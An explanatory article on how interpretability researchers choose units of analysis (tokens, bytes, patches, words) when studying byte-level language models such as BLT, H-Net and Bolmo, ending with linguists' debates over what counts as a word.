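# Choosing Units of Analysis for Interpretability in Models Without Fixed Tokens

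## What is a unit of analysis, and why does it matter?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. For a language model (a network that predicts text), a typical finding is that some internal signal rises when the text is about court cases, or that one word in a prompt pushed the model toward a certain answer. The unit of analysis is the stretch of input to which a finding like this applies, for example the text where the signal rose or the word that influenced the answer.

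Researchers have hardly had to think about the unit of analysis for most language models, because these models receive text already cut into tokens. Some newer models instead read raw bytes and group them as they go into patches of varying length. Researchers studying these models have to decide which unit a finding is about. The sentence "the cats sat quietly" shows what that decision involves.

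### Tokens and activations

A computer stores that sentence as 20 bytes, one for each letter and space, while a reader sees four words. Most language models take in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, converts the text into tokens before the model runs. Interpretability researchers still use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is small and open. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes in up to 1,024 at a time, according to the tutorial *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). Its tokenizer splits the example sentence into four tokens: "the", " cats", " sat" and " quietly". Each space goes with the word after it, so the tokens are three, five, four and eight bytes long.

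The neat match with words comes from the way engineers build tokenizers. GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding, a procedure that starts from single bytes, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new vocabulary entry, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one entry and rarer ones stay in pieces. Most tokenizers also get some help beforehand. *TokDrift* (2025), which compares the tokenizers of 19 open models, describes a first pass that splits text into words, punctuation runs and short runs of digits before any merging starts. A token made this way can be smaller than a word, but it will not usually run from one word into the next. (CodeQwen-1.5, a model for programming, skips the first pass.)

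Even so, tokens differ from words. GPT-2 has separate tokens for " sat", "sat", " Sat" and "Sat", which are unrelated entries in the tokenizer's vocabulary. All four appear in a list on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse the internals of language models.

The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). A series of layers then updates these vectors. The vector at one position and one layer is called an activation. A mechanism called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, so an activation belongs to one position in the text but may represent much more than the token there. After a few layers, for example, the activation at " quietly" can hold information about cats and sitting as well as quietness.

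### Features, probes and attribution scores

The individual numbers in an activation rarely mean much on their own. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a common explanation, that a model represents more properties than it has numbers to hold them, so it represents each one as a direction across many numbers. A feature is a direction meant to represent one property of the input.

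A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for these directions. It takes in an activation $x$, describes it with a few features from a large learned set, and tries to rebuild it from that description:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

The encoder uses the matrix $M$ and the offset $b$ to turn the activation into one score per feature, and ReLU sets every negative score to zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature direction $f_i$ by its score $c_i$ and adds the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that the score measures how much of a feature is in use and the direction specifies what the feature represents.

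Training keeps the description short. Cunningham and colleagues minimise $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the scores, so using a feature is worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Other SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest scores, which limits each unit to $k$ features. An SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on the smallest GPT-2 has 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers. According to its Neuronpedia page, one of these features responds to the word "quietly" and is active on 0.005% of tokens, or about one in 20,000.

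SAEs find features without a researcher specifying what to look for. With a probe, the researcher picks a property and trains a small classifier to read it from activations. To test whether a model represents grammatical number, one could collect the activations at thousands of nouns, label each noun as singular or plural, and train the probe to tell the two apart. If the probe does well on nouns that weren't in its training data, the information is present at that position and layer, though the model may not use it. This method assumes that a word like "cats" has a single activation at each layer. When the word covers several positions, the researcher has to pick one or pool them, which means combining their activations into a single vector, for example by averaging. The word is then a span, a continuous stretch of input of any length, no matter who chose its boundaries.

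Attribution divides responsibility for a model's output among parts of the input or of the model. The simplest method replaces one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changed. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates attribution on a prompt that has the model predict the interests of Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida. Replacing the city with Seattle shows how much the city contributed to the prediction of golf. In Captum, the user chooses whether a part is a token, a word, a phrase or a whole sentence.

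### Three choices inside one word

Suppose a researcher reports that GPT-2 has a feature for "quietly". That claim depends on three separate choices, each usually called the "unit": the position where the researcher reads the activation, the span over which they score the feature, and the text shown to the person or model that names it.

How much of the sentence a single token's vector can reflect depends on where in the model it is read. In Bloom's set, the "sat" feature comes from the point before GPT-2's first layer, where the vector contains only the token's identity and its place in the sequence. A feature there can hardly be anything but a token detector. The "quietly" feature comes from one layer later, where some context has already mixed in.

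The span over which researchers score a feature can differ from the position where they read its activation. To describe how strongly a feature is present in "the cats sat quietly", a researcher could give its value at one token, its highest value in the sentence, or its average over all four tokens. A feature can also be active at one position but bear on text at another. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that responds to apostrophes. Removing it from the activations lowered the prediction of "s", which often comes next, more than any other prediction. The feature could be described by the apostrophe it responds to or, about as fairly, by the text that follows.

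Researchers also have to choose the text used to label features. Because there are thousands of features, they mostly use a language model to label them. In the procedure that Cunningham and colleagues used, the labelling model gets samples of text where the feature is active and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other samples. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The content of the samples matters a good deal. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that labelling models sometimes miss patterns that depend on the next or previous token rather than the current one.

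The "quietly" feature has two labels on Neuronpedia, each written by a different model from tokens paired with activation values. One label is "signs of quiet actions or behaviors" and the other just names the word. Testing which is right would require text in which somebody is quiet but the word "quietly" doesn't appear. A researcher can also look at the tokens that a feature makes more likely, and may reach a completely different interpretation. On Neuronpedia, a GPT-2 feature labeled "mentions of 'cats'" most strongly promotes "wana", "ats", "heet" and "abase", which look like the endings of various words.

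With an ordinary tokenizer, the token is the default for all three choices. The researcher reads the activation at a token, scores the feature at that token, and highlights the same token for the labeller, usually with some surrounding text. *Latent Terms* (2026) describes training on individual token activations as simply how SAEs for language models work. Most interpretability results so far come from models with tokenizers, so they reflect this default, whether or not the researchers chose it deliberately.

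Without a tokenizer, a researcher can end up using a different unit for each of these choices. A byte-level model might group the example as "the c", "ats s", "at qui" and "etly". (This grouping is invented; real models follow rules that usually give more sensible boundaries.) The main network would have four positions, as GPT-2 does, but none would correspond to "cats". A researcher could read the activation at "ats s", score the feature over the word "cats" and show the labeller the whole sentence. Each step is defensible, but the resulting label describes a stretch of text that the model never handled as one piece.

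### How a wrong unit misleads

A feature can describe a fragment of spelling. Tokenizers already cause this on a small scale. Miglani and colleagues give the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into " sp" and "ending". A labeller who saw only "ending" in a few samples might reasonably conclude that the feature is about how things end.

The usual scoring may even favour fragments. Of the first five features Cunningham and colleagues list from an early layer of their model, the two with the best interpretability scores are one mainly for the number 5 (0.57) and one for the letter W and words beginning with it (0.55). A feature for legal terms and court cases scores 0.19. Five features are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result from token-by-token scoring, because a single token is enough to tell whether a word begins with W but often not whether the subject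 is law.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures the problem on a larger scale, in models with tokenizers. For each top-ranked feature, it computes how much of the feature's total activation falls on 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the features have more than half of their activation on those tokens. A label naming something abstract therefore needs more support than a list of strong examples. Some of these features may still represent concepts rather than spelling, since a feature for cats would also activate mostly on "cat", "cats", "kitten" and a few others.

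*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) builds that demand into its labelling instructions. The labelling model receives ten strong activations of a feature, and the feature counts as a concept only if one idea best explains at least six of them and no surface rule, such as an exact token or a fixed phrase, would be enough on its own. The instructions also tell the labeller not to treat text merely continuing across a cut as a pattern, a sensible precaution because the experimenter chose where to cut.

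The opposite error is to split one concept across several units. "Palm Coast" is one place but at least two tokens. If an attribution method replaces "Palm" but not "Coast", the prompt will probably name a city that does not exist, and the change in the output will partly measure the effect of the nonexistent name. Miglani and colleagues therefore treat the city as one unit, with a score of 1.08 for its contribution to "golfing", and score "FL" separately at 0.61. They point out that city and state are so closely linked that it may make sense to merge them too. The merged unit would get its own score, which need not be the sum of the two. The measured influence of where Dave lives therefore depends on how much of the text is counted as the place.

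Scores for long and short units may also not be comparable, often for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose a feature is active by chance at 1% of positions, independently at each. If each span is scored by the feature's highest value in it, the feature will appear in about 4% of four-position spans and 18% of 20-position spans, so long spans will look richer in features. Averaging has the reverse effect, because one strong activation contributes a quarter of its value to the average over four positions but only a twentieth over 20.

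Sparsity figures also depend on the unit. An SAE limited to 32 active features per unit can activate up to 128 on the example sentence if the unit is the token, 640 if it is the byte, and 32 if it is the sentence. The 0.005% for the "quietly" feature is a share of tokens. If we count bytes instead, at the example's average of five per token, the figure for a feature that is active once per occurrence of the word drops to 0.001%, even though the text and the model are the same.

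## How do models without a tokenizer choose their own units?

The simplest way to group bytes is to cut after every fourth one. The sentence "the cats sat quietly" then becomes "the ", "cats", " sat", " qui" and "etly". With "cat" in place of "cats", every later cut shifts by one character relative to the words, giving "the ", "cat ", "sat ", "quie" and "tly". MegaByte, a byte-level model from 2023, uses fixed-length groups like these, called patches. Grouping makes such a model practical to run because its large main network runs once per patch instead of once per byte. The four designs below place boundaries based on the text instead of at fixed intervals.

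### Byte Latent Transformer: cut where the next byte is hard to predict

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, start a new patch wherever the next byte is hard to predict. Their model, BLT, relies on a second and much smaller language model, usually with 100 million parameters, whose only job is to predict the next byte. At each position the small model gives a probability to each of the 256 possible bytes. The entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

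$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i}) \, \log_2 p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p_e$ is the small model's probability and $x_{<i}$ stands for all the bytes before position $i$. The entropy is 0 when one byte is certain and 8 bits when all 256 are equally likely. (The BLT paper prints the formula without its minus sign, which would make the entropies negative. Akylzhanov (2026), in *KazByte*, a proposal to add BLT-style patches to an existing model for Kazakh, has the sign right.)

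Pagnoni and colleagues try two rules for turning entropies into boundaries. Byte $i$ starts a new patch if

$$H(x_i) > \theta_g \qquad \text{or, under the other rule,} \qquad H(x_i) - H(x_{i-1}) > \theta_r.$$

The first rule tests for high entropy and the second for a sudden rise in it. The entropies below are invented but follow the usual pattern, in which the first letter of a word is the hardest to predict.

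| Bytes (␣ is a space) | Invented entropies, in bits |
|---|---|
| t h e ␣ | 4.5, 1.6, 0.5, 0.7 |
| c a t s ␣ | 4.3, 2.4, 1.9, 1.2, 0.4 |
| s a t ␣ | 3.9, 2.2, 1.3, 0.6 |
| q u i e t l y | 3.6, 0.1, 1.7, 0.5, 0.2, 1.1, 0.1 |

With $\theta_g = 3$, the first rule gives four patches: "the ", "cats ", "sat " and "quietly". Lowering the threshold to 2 gives six, because the second letters of "cats" and "sat" now count as hard too: "the ", "c", "ats ", "s", "at " and "quietly". An example in the BLT paper has a similar split, with the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" in one patch and the rest of the name in another. The second rule with $\theta_r = 1$ gives "the ", "cats ", "sat ", "qu" and "ietly", because the "u" after a "q" is almost certain and the entropy then jumps by 1.6 bits at the "i".

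Both rules use only earlier text, because BLT must decide whether a new patch begins before it generates the next byte. They depend heavily on that text, so the same word can form one patch in one place and two in another. Repetition has the largest effect. In multiple-choice questions, which repeat a lot of wording, Pagnoni and colleagues found that patches grew longer as the repeated text became easier to predict. For their largest run, they cleared the small model's context at every new line and used the second rule, which is less affected by this "entropy drift". Low entropy is also an imperfect guide to where computation is needed. According to *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026), entropy patching skips computed values when few patches are allowed.

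That budget depends on the threshold, which Pagnoni and colleagues choose to give a desired average patch length on the training data, such as 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes. After training their 8-billion-parameter model, they lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1, which improved its test scores but required more steps. A researcher could therefore compare how the same weights process the same text under two segmentations, which is hard to do with a fixed tokenizer.

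After setting the patch boundaries, BLT processes the text in three stages. First, a small local encoder gives every byte a vector. Even before the encoder's first layer, this vector includes entries from lookup tables for the last three to eight bytes, so the "s" that ends "cats" starts out different from the "s" that begins "sat". Attention then adds information from a window of earlier bytes, which can extend across patch boundaries, and a pooling step combines the bytes of each patch into one patch vector. Second, the global transformer, which does most of the computation, processes the patch vectors much as an ordinary language model processes tokens. Third, a small local decoder combines the global transformer's outputs with the byte vectors and predicts the text one byte at a time.

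In the decoder, each byte draws on the global transformer's output for the previous patch, except the last byte of a patch, which draws on the output for its own patch (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026, *Fast Byte Latent Transformer*). With the four-patch segmentation above, the output for "the " therefore contributes to predicting every letter of "cats ".

Kallini and colleagues also change how BLT generates text, in models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Their fastest variant, BLT-D, starts from a block of masked bytes and fills in several at once. The bytes in a block attend to each other in both directions, so the activation at a generated byte can hold information about text to its right. The blocks have a fixed length and can run past the end of a patch, so researchers have another unit to track. BLT-S lets the decoder continue past the patch boundary byte by byte, then checks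 this draft with the full model. It produces the same text as BLT when BLT always picks the most likely byte. BLT-DV combines the two methods by checking BLT-D's blocks. Kallini and colleagues estimate that these methods cut memory traffic, the main bottleneck in generation, by up to 92% for BLT-D, 81% for BLT-DV and 77% for BLT-S. BLT-D loses some accuracy at the largest reductions.

### H-Net: learn the boundaries along with everything else

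BLT's small model trains separately, so nothing in the training of the main model can move a boundary that turns out to be unhelpful. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, train the boundaries and the rest of the model together. In their model, H-Net, a small encoder turns each byte into a vector $\hat{x}_t$. A routing module then compares each vector with the one before it:

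$$s_t = \cos\left(A\hat{x}_t,\; B\hat{x}_{t-1}\right), \qquad p_t = \frac{1 - s_t}{2}$$

Here $s_t$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors after the learned matrices $A$ and $B$ have transformed them, and $p_t$ is the boundary probability. A similarity of 0.8 gives a boundary probability of 0.1, and a similarity of −0.6 gives 0.8. Byte $t$ starts a new patch (called a chunk in H-Net) if $p_t$ is at least 0.5, and the first byte always does. The rule is based on the idea that neighbouring vectors are similar inside a word or phrase and differ where the context changes.

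H-Net then downsamples, passing only the vectors at boundary bytes to its main network. The encoder processes bytes from left to right and carries a running summary, so these vectors can still represent the bytes before them. A side connection also takes every byte's vector directly to the decoder.

Training such a model is difficult because a boundary is either present or absent, while gradient descent needs quantities that change gradually. Hwang and colleagues get around this by smoothing the main network's outputs:

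$$m_j = r_j\,o_j + (1-r_j)\,m_{j-1}$$

In this formula, $j$ counts patches, $o_j$ is the main network's output for a patch, and $r_j$ is the probability of the boundary that started that patch. If that probability is 0.8, the smoothed vector $m_j$ is 80% this patch's output and 20% the blend from earlier patches. A small change in a boundary probability makes a small change in the prediction, so training can raise or lower the probability depending on whether the boundary helps. H-Net copies each smoothed vector to all the bytes up to the next boundary, and the decoder uses these copies to predict the next byte. When Hwang and colleagues removed the smoothing, the average patch length fluctuated widely during training and the predictions got worse.

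Prediction alone would not keep the patches at a useful length. The model could start a patch at almost every byte, which is slow, or at almost none, which loses information. A ratio loss therefore pulls it toward a target of $N$ bytes per patch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)FG + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

$F$ is the share of bytes that start a patch, and $G$ is the average boundary probability. For a target of six bytes, the loss is 1 when both equal one sixth, 1.8 when both are one half, and 6 when every byte starts a patch. Hwang and colleagues multiply this loss by 0.03 before adding it to the prediction loss, so it only weakly pushes the model toward the target. Their models with a target of six averaged 4.7 to 4.8 bytes per patch. Engineers choose the target and can change it during training. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical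 Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) raise it from 5 to 6.5. The units in such a model would probably differ between early and late checkpoints, which complicates any study of how features develop.

The main network can be another H-Net, which groups the patches into larger ones. With a target of three units per patch at each of two stages, the final patches would ideally average nine bytes. The largest two-stage models averaged 6.9 on English, 5.8 on Chinese and 7.2 on code. In Hwang and colleagues' samples, the first stage puts boundaries at spaces and at the first few letters of words, and the second forms groups such as "the backbone" and "such as". *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a later piece from Cartesia, where two of H-Net's three authors work, illustrates the stages by splitting "The end of tokens" first into four words and then into "The end of" and "tokens". A one-stage H-Net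 mostly cuts at spaces, though it often still separates words when Hwang and colleagues remove the spaces. Other evidence addresses how well such units match words and morphemes in general.

### Bolmo: convert a model that had a tokenizer

An H-Net boundary depends on the byte where it falls and on everything before it, but never on later text, which a tokenizer can use. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Hello Wor!" and "Hello World!". A tokenizer would end a token after "Wor" in the first but not in the second, although the two texts are identical up to that point. Similarly, a model that ends a patch after "flower" in "the flowerbed" without looking ahead would have to do the same in "the flowers".

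This matters to Minixhofer and colleagues because they build byte-level models by converting tokenized ones. Bolmo 7B starts as Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It keeps Olmo's transformer as its main network and adds new byte-level parts around it. Those parts need to produce units that the transformer can already process, so the units must be very close to Olmo's tokens.

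Bolmo's boundary predictor uses the same formula as H-Net's, comparing each byte with the next. H-Net then passes the main network the vector at the first byte of the new patch, while Bolmo passes the vector at the last byte of the finished patch. If a boundary falls between "flower" and "bed", H-Net's vector encodes "flowerb" and Bolmo's encodes only "flower". Bolmo therefore has to determine one byte in advance whether a patch is about to end.

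In a prompt, Bolmo can use the next byte to decide whether a patch ends. During generation the next byte doesn't exist yet, so Bolmo predicts boundaries as part of the text. Its decoder has 512 possible outputs instead of 256, because each byte has one version that ends a patch and one that doesn't. Bolmo thus has two boundary predictors, a shallow one with a byte of lookahead for prompts and a deep one without lookahead for output. The two can place boundaries differently, so the same sentence can have different units depending on whether a user or the model wrote it. A researcher who feeds Bolmo's saved output back in as a prompt should check that the boundaries haven't moved.

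In the first step of the conversion, the new parts train on 9.8 billion tokens of text while Olmo's transformer stays frozen. The prompt predictor learns to copy the boundaries of Olmo's tokenizer and soon gets more than 99% of them right. In the second step, the whole model trains on 39.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of a typical training run. Because Bolmo learns its boundaries from a tokenizer, it chooses its own units only in a weak sense. To get longer units, Minixhofer and colleagues merge neighbouring tokens in the training examples until the patches reach a target average length. The model learns to copy those boundaries instead, though it doesn't match the target exactly. Merging the most frequent pairs worked better than merging the pairs with the lowest entropy, contrary to what earlier work on entropy patching would suggest. They suspect that this is peculiar to converted models.

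Bolmo also uses Olmo's vocabulary when it represents bytes. To each byte's vector, it adds the embedding (the stored vector) that Olmo has for the longest token ending at that byte. If " cats" is in the vocabulary, the vector at the final "s" contains the whole word's embedding before Bolmo's first layer runs. A probe that found word meanings at Bolmo's bytes might only be detecting these added embeddings.

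### Subword segmental models: use every segmentation at once

BLT, H-Net and Bolmo each settle on one segmentation of a text. Subword segmental models, which read characters, do not. They compute the probability of a text $D$ by adding up its probability under every possible segmentation $T$, as *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation for Morphologically Diverse Languages* (2025) sets out:

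$$p(D) = \sum_{T \in \pi(D)} p(D, T)$$

The word "cats" has eight segmentations, from a single piece to four separate letters. In general $n$ symbols have $2^{n-1}$, as *A Masked Segmental Language Model for Unsupervised Natural Language Segmentation* (2021) points out, so a 20-character sentence would have more than half a million. Calculating each one separately is out of the question for longer texts. Instead, the model works from left to right and keeps a running total $\alpha_k$ for the first $k$ characters:

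$$\alpha_k = \sum_{j} \alpha_{j-1}\; p(c_{j:k} \mid c_{<j}), \qquad \alpha_0 = 1$$

Each term covers the segmentations whose last piece runs from character $j$ to character $k$. If "cats" is the whole text, its total is the probability of "cats" as one piece, plus $\alpha_1$ times the probability of "ats" after "c", plus $\alpha_2$ times that of "ts" after "ca", plus $\alpha_3$ times that of "s" after "cat". The recursion works because the probability of a piece depends on the characters before it but not on how the model split them. *The Learning Dynamics of Subword Segmentation* uses this recursion in pretraining. The original model, from *Subword Segmental Language Modelling for Nguni Languages* (2022), also keeps every piece inside a single word, which further reduces the number of possible segmentations.

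Suppose, with invented numbers, that "cats" as one piece has probability 0.0010, "cat" followed by "s" has 0.0008, and the other six segmentations add up to 0.0002. The single piece accounts for half of the total, and "cat" plus "s" accounts for 40%. A researcher who reported only the most probable segmentation would leave out the other half of the total. The shares also depend on later letters in the word, because "cat" is a more likely piece in "cats" than in "catalogue". Later words do not affect the shares. There is no target for the average length of a piece.

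When generating text, a model must decide whether to continue the current piece or end it. *Subword Segmental Machine Translation* (2023), which applies the method to the output of a translation system, considers candidate characters for both options and looks one character ahead before choosing.

### Where can a researcher read activations?

Researchers can read a model's representations at three broad points in the three byte-level designs: at the bytes before grouping, at the patches, and at the bytes after the model has spread the patch information back over them. Subword segmental models don't have the second and third points in this form.

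| Model | Before grouping | At the unit | After grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT | The byte, the three to eight bytes ending there, and a window of earlier bytes | All bytes of the patch, plus earlier patches | Bytes so far, plus the output for the previous patch (for its own patch at the last byte) |
| H-Net | A running summary of the bytes so far | The summary at the patch's first byte, plus earlier patches | The byte's own vector, plus a blend of this and earlier patches' outputs |
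| Bolmo | A running summary, plus the embedding of the longest matching Olmo token | The summary at the patch's last byte, plus earlier patches | The byte's own vector, plus the latest patch's output |
| Subword segmental | A summary of the characters so far | No single vector; one state for each possible start and each position after it | Nothing separate: the model adds up probabilities |

H-Net's patches are easy to misread because each patch's vector comes from its first character. Suppose H-Net cuts the example at its spaces, into "the", " cats", " sat" and " quietly". The vector for " cats" comes from the space, before the encoder reaches the "c", so it can hold "the " but nothing of "cats" except as a guess. *SOMBRERO* (2026), a study of where H-Nets put their boundaries, describes the same offset in the output, where a patch that starts at a space begins to affect predictions with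 the next word's first letter, and the previous patch predicts the space. A researcher who highlighted " cats" for a labeller would be showing text that the vector helps to predict, not the text it encodes. With BLT and Bolmo, the highlighted patch is the text that the vector covers.

BLT's patch vectors already contain some information about earlier text when they enter the global transformer, unlike the token vectors in a model such as GPT-2, which contain none before the first layer. A researcher who wants patch vectors that depend only on their own bytes could use a simpler model, such as the one in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026), which encodes each group of four bytes without attention.

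The designs also respond differently to activation edits, which researchers commonly use to test whether a feature matters. In BLT, no edit to the main model can move a boundary in a prompt, because the small entropy model has already placed them all. In H-Net and Bolmo, the boundaries come from the encoder's own vectors. Editing those vectors can create or remove a patch, which changes the number of positions in the main network and leaves no simple way to match positions before and after the edit.

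### How do these models compare with tokenized ones?

Average uncertainty per token is a poor way to compare models that use different tokens, so researchers use bits per byte, which is the total number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better. They also compare accuracy on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. The averages below come from different sets of tests, so only those in the same row are comparable. Parameter counts in the H-Net and Bolmo rows cover the whole model.

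| Byte-level model | Tokenized model | Average accuracy, byte-level | Average accuracy, tokenized |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLT, 8B | Llama 3 design, 8B | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| H-Net, one stage, 1.3B | Transformer, 1.3B | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| H-Net, two stages, 1.6B | Transformer, 1.3B | 58.2% | 55.5% |
| Bolmo 1B, 1.47B | OLMo 2 1B, 1.48B | 58.2% | 58.3% |

In the BLT and H-Net rows, both models were trained from scratch with matched computation. BLT leads on four of seven tests, and its lead is partly due to the lower threshold, which requires extra steps. The two-stage H-Net has a clearer advantage. It also predicts text better than the tokenized model, at 0.715 bits per byte against 0.730, and overtook it after 30 billion bytes of training.

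In tests by Minixhofer and colleagues, BLT and H-Net scored lower than tokenized models that people actually use. The public version of BLT 7B scored 49.0% on multiple-choice science questions, compared with 66.3% for Olmo 3 7B. On their tests for smaller models, the two H-Nets averaged 52.5% and 53.2%, well behind OLMo 2 1B. These models had different training data, so the gaps do not isolate the effect of the tokenizer. But the gaps fit the reason Minixhofer and colleagues give for converting an existing model, which is that training methods for tokenized models improve too fast for byte-level models trained from scratch to keep up.

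Bolmo 7B closes most of the gap. It scores 65.5% on the science questions and 40.7% on code, where Olmo 3 scores 39.5%, but only 48.9% on mathematics against Olmo 3's 55.3%. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the extra training, since Olmo 3 also scores lower when trained further on the same data. Bolmo's largest gain is on questions about spelling and characters, where it scores 75.1% against Olmo 3's 56.0%. However, its training data included synthetic exercises of that kind, and the three other byte-level models in the comparison scored below 50%, so access to bytes evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can spell.

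Two studies from late 2026 help separate the effect of bytes from the effect of grouping. In one, Maliyawala and Lisal trained two models with about 350 million parameters on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, one with fixed four-byte patches and one with a tokenizer. The patch model needed 5.2% more bits per byte overall and 9.3% more on code, though they ran each model only once. They also show that such comparisons are fragile. When they tested the tokenized model on stretches longer than those it had trained on, its result on code worsened from 0.600 to 0.843 bits per byte, enough to make the patch model (0.656) look better.

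In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) run the full network at every byte instead of grouping bytes. Their byte models predict text better than tokenized models with the same number of parameters, but always worse than tokenized models trained with the same amount of computation. Their main models range from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On a test of word and letter manipulation, the largest byte model scores 99.9% and its tokenized counterpart 80.8%. The two studies suggest that reading bytes can help, but that a model needs a good way of grouping them to justify the extra computation.

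The newest results favour byte-level models more strongly. In October 2026 Cartesia reported a new generation of H-Nets that match an open 3-billion-parameter transformer with a tenth of the computation and data. *Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* (henry, 2026) reports that researchers at Meta and the University of Washington have trained small byte-level models to imitate Llama 3 8B. Extrapolating from their results, the researchers predict that this method will overtake token-by-token imitation as computation grows and reach a ceiling four percentage points higher in average accuracy.

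No widely used language model appears to work in any of these ways yet. Most current open models still use byte-pair encoding or a similar tokenizer, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), and their vocabularies have grown from 50,000 entries in GPT-2 to 262,000 in Google's Gemma 3. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote that all leading models relied on subword tokens, and in May 2026 Kallini and colleagues still described adoption of byte-level models as limited. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October announcement of the Bolmo work's publication in *Nature*, says that byte-level models are not yet a viable alternative in practice. It adds that the model behind ChatGPT splits "LMU München" into "LM", "U" and "München". Researchers who want to study chosen units can still download BLT, H-Net and Bolmo, the largest of which is about the size of Olmo 3 7B.

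## What do linguists count as a unit?

The natural way to judge the patches of a byte-level model is to compare them with words, which assumes that we can identify where words begin and end. Linguists have worked on this problem for about a century without agreeing on a test. A separate line of research, begun in the 1950s, looks for units in the statistics of speech without first defining a word.

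### What is a word?

The American linguist Leonard Bloomfield gave the best-known definition of a word in 1933. He called a form free if it can stand alone as a complete utterance, as "money" can in answer to "What do you need?" He defined a word as a minimum free form, meaning a free form that does not divide completely into smaller free forms. "Quietly" is a word because "-ly" cannot stand alone.

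*The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax* (Haspelmath, 2011) shows that this definition is both too strict and too loose. "Firewater" counts as a phrase because it divides completely into "fire" and "water". "To Lagos" counts as a single word because "to" needs something after it. "The cats" in "the cats sat quietly" would be one word for the same reason.

Haspelmath is looking for a test that works in every language and gives roughly the units that spelling separates with spaces. He first rules out some shortcuts, including asking speakers, because people who can read a language with spaces have learned from its spelling where the words end. He knows of only one experiment that avoids this problem. A linguist named Peterson gave 12 sentences of Kharia, a language of India, to six Kharia speakers who had learned to read in Hindi. They disagreed about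 the number of words in every sentence. The answers ranged from one word to four for one sentence and from seven to ten for another. Six people is a small group, but their disagreement on all 12 sentences suggests that they had no clear shared sense of what a word is.

Spaces are also poor evidence of word boundaries. Western scribes mostly wrote without them until about a thousand years ago, and Chinese and Japanese writers still do. German spelling separates the infinitive marker "zu" from the verb in "zu gehen" ("to go") but not in "wegzugehen" ("to go away"). Sound patterns also give conflicting boundaries. In Turkish, the stretch over which vowels adapt to one another differs from the stretch that matters for stress.

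That leaves grammar. Haspelmath examines ten criteria from the literature and finds counterexamples to all of them.

| Criterion | The idea | A case that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Potential pauses | Speakers can pause between words but not inside them | Dalabon speakers in Australia can pause twice inside one verb form meaning "he will get firewood" |
| Free occurrence | A word can be a whole utterance | "To" cannot |
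| Mobility and fixedness | Words can move, but the parts of a word keep their order | Prefixes in Chintang, a language of Nepal, can change order |
| Uninterruptibility | Nothing can come between the parts of a word | Nothing can come between "very" and "good" in "very good food" |
| Non-selectivity | Words combine with many kinds of neighbour, affixes with one | Òko, a language of Nigeria, marks location with a high tone on whatever starts the phrase, and a tone can hardly be a word |
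| Non-coordinatability | "And" cannot join parts of words | "Pro- and anti-war" |
| Anaphoric islandhood | A pronoun cannot refer to part of a word | "McCarthyites are now puzzled by him" |
| Nonextractability | Part of a word cannot move to the front of a sentence | Many parts of phrases cannot move either |
| Irregular sound changes | These happen only inside words | Russian "s" ("with") becomes "so" before "mnoj" ("me") but not before "mneniem" ("opinion") |
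| Mismatches of form and meaning | These happen only inside words | French "du" combines "of" and "the", which are normally separate words |

Mobility distinguishes "yesterday", which can go at either end of "I saw her", from "-ly", which has to follow "quiet". It is harder to apply to forms like Latin "cum" ("with"), which comes before the noun in "cum grano salis" ("with a grain of salt") and after the pronoun in "mecum" ("with me"). Grammars traditionally call it a word in the first phrase and a suffix in the second, but a linguist could just as well call it one word that moves. The choice depends on whether the two uses count as the same construction, which the mobility criterion can't determine.

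"He loved" is two words under the uninterruptibility test, because the free form "never" fits between them. But the test would make "both my" in "both my parents" a single word, because nothing fits between "both" and "my", and nobody regards "both my" as a word. The test can also split what linguists treat as a single word. In Pawnee, a North American language, "tā-tu-kut" means "I have cut it for you" and "tā-tu-rīks-kut" means "I have cut your arrow", with the noun "rīks" ("arrow") in the middle of the word.

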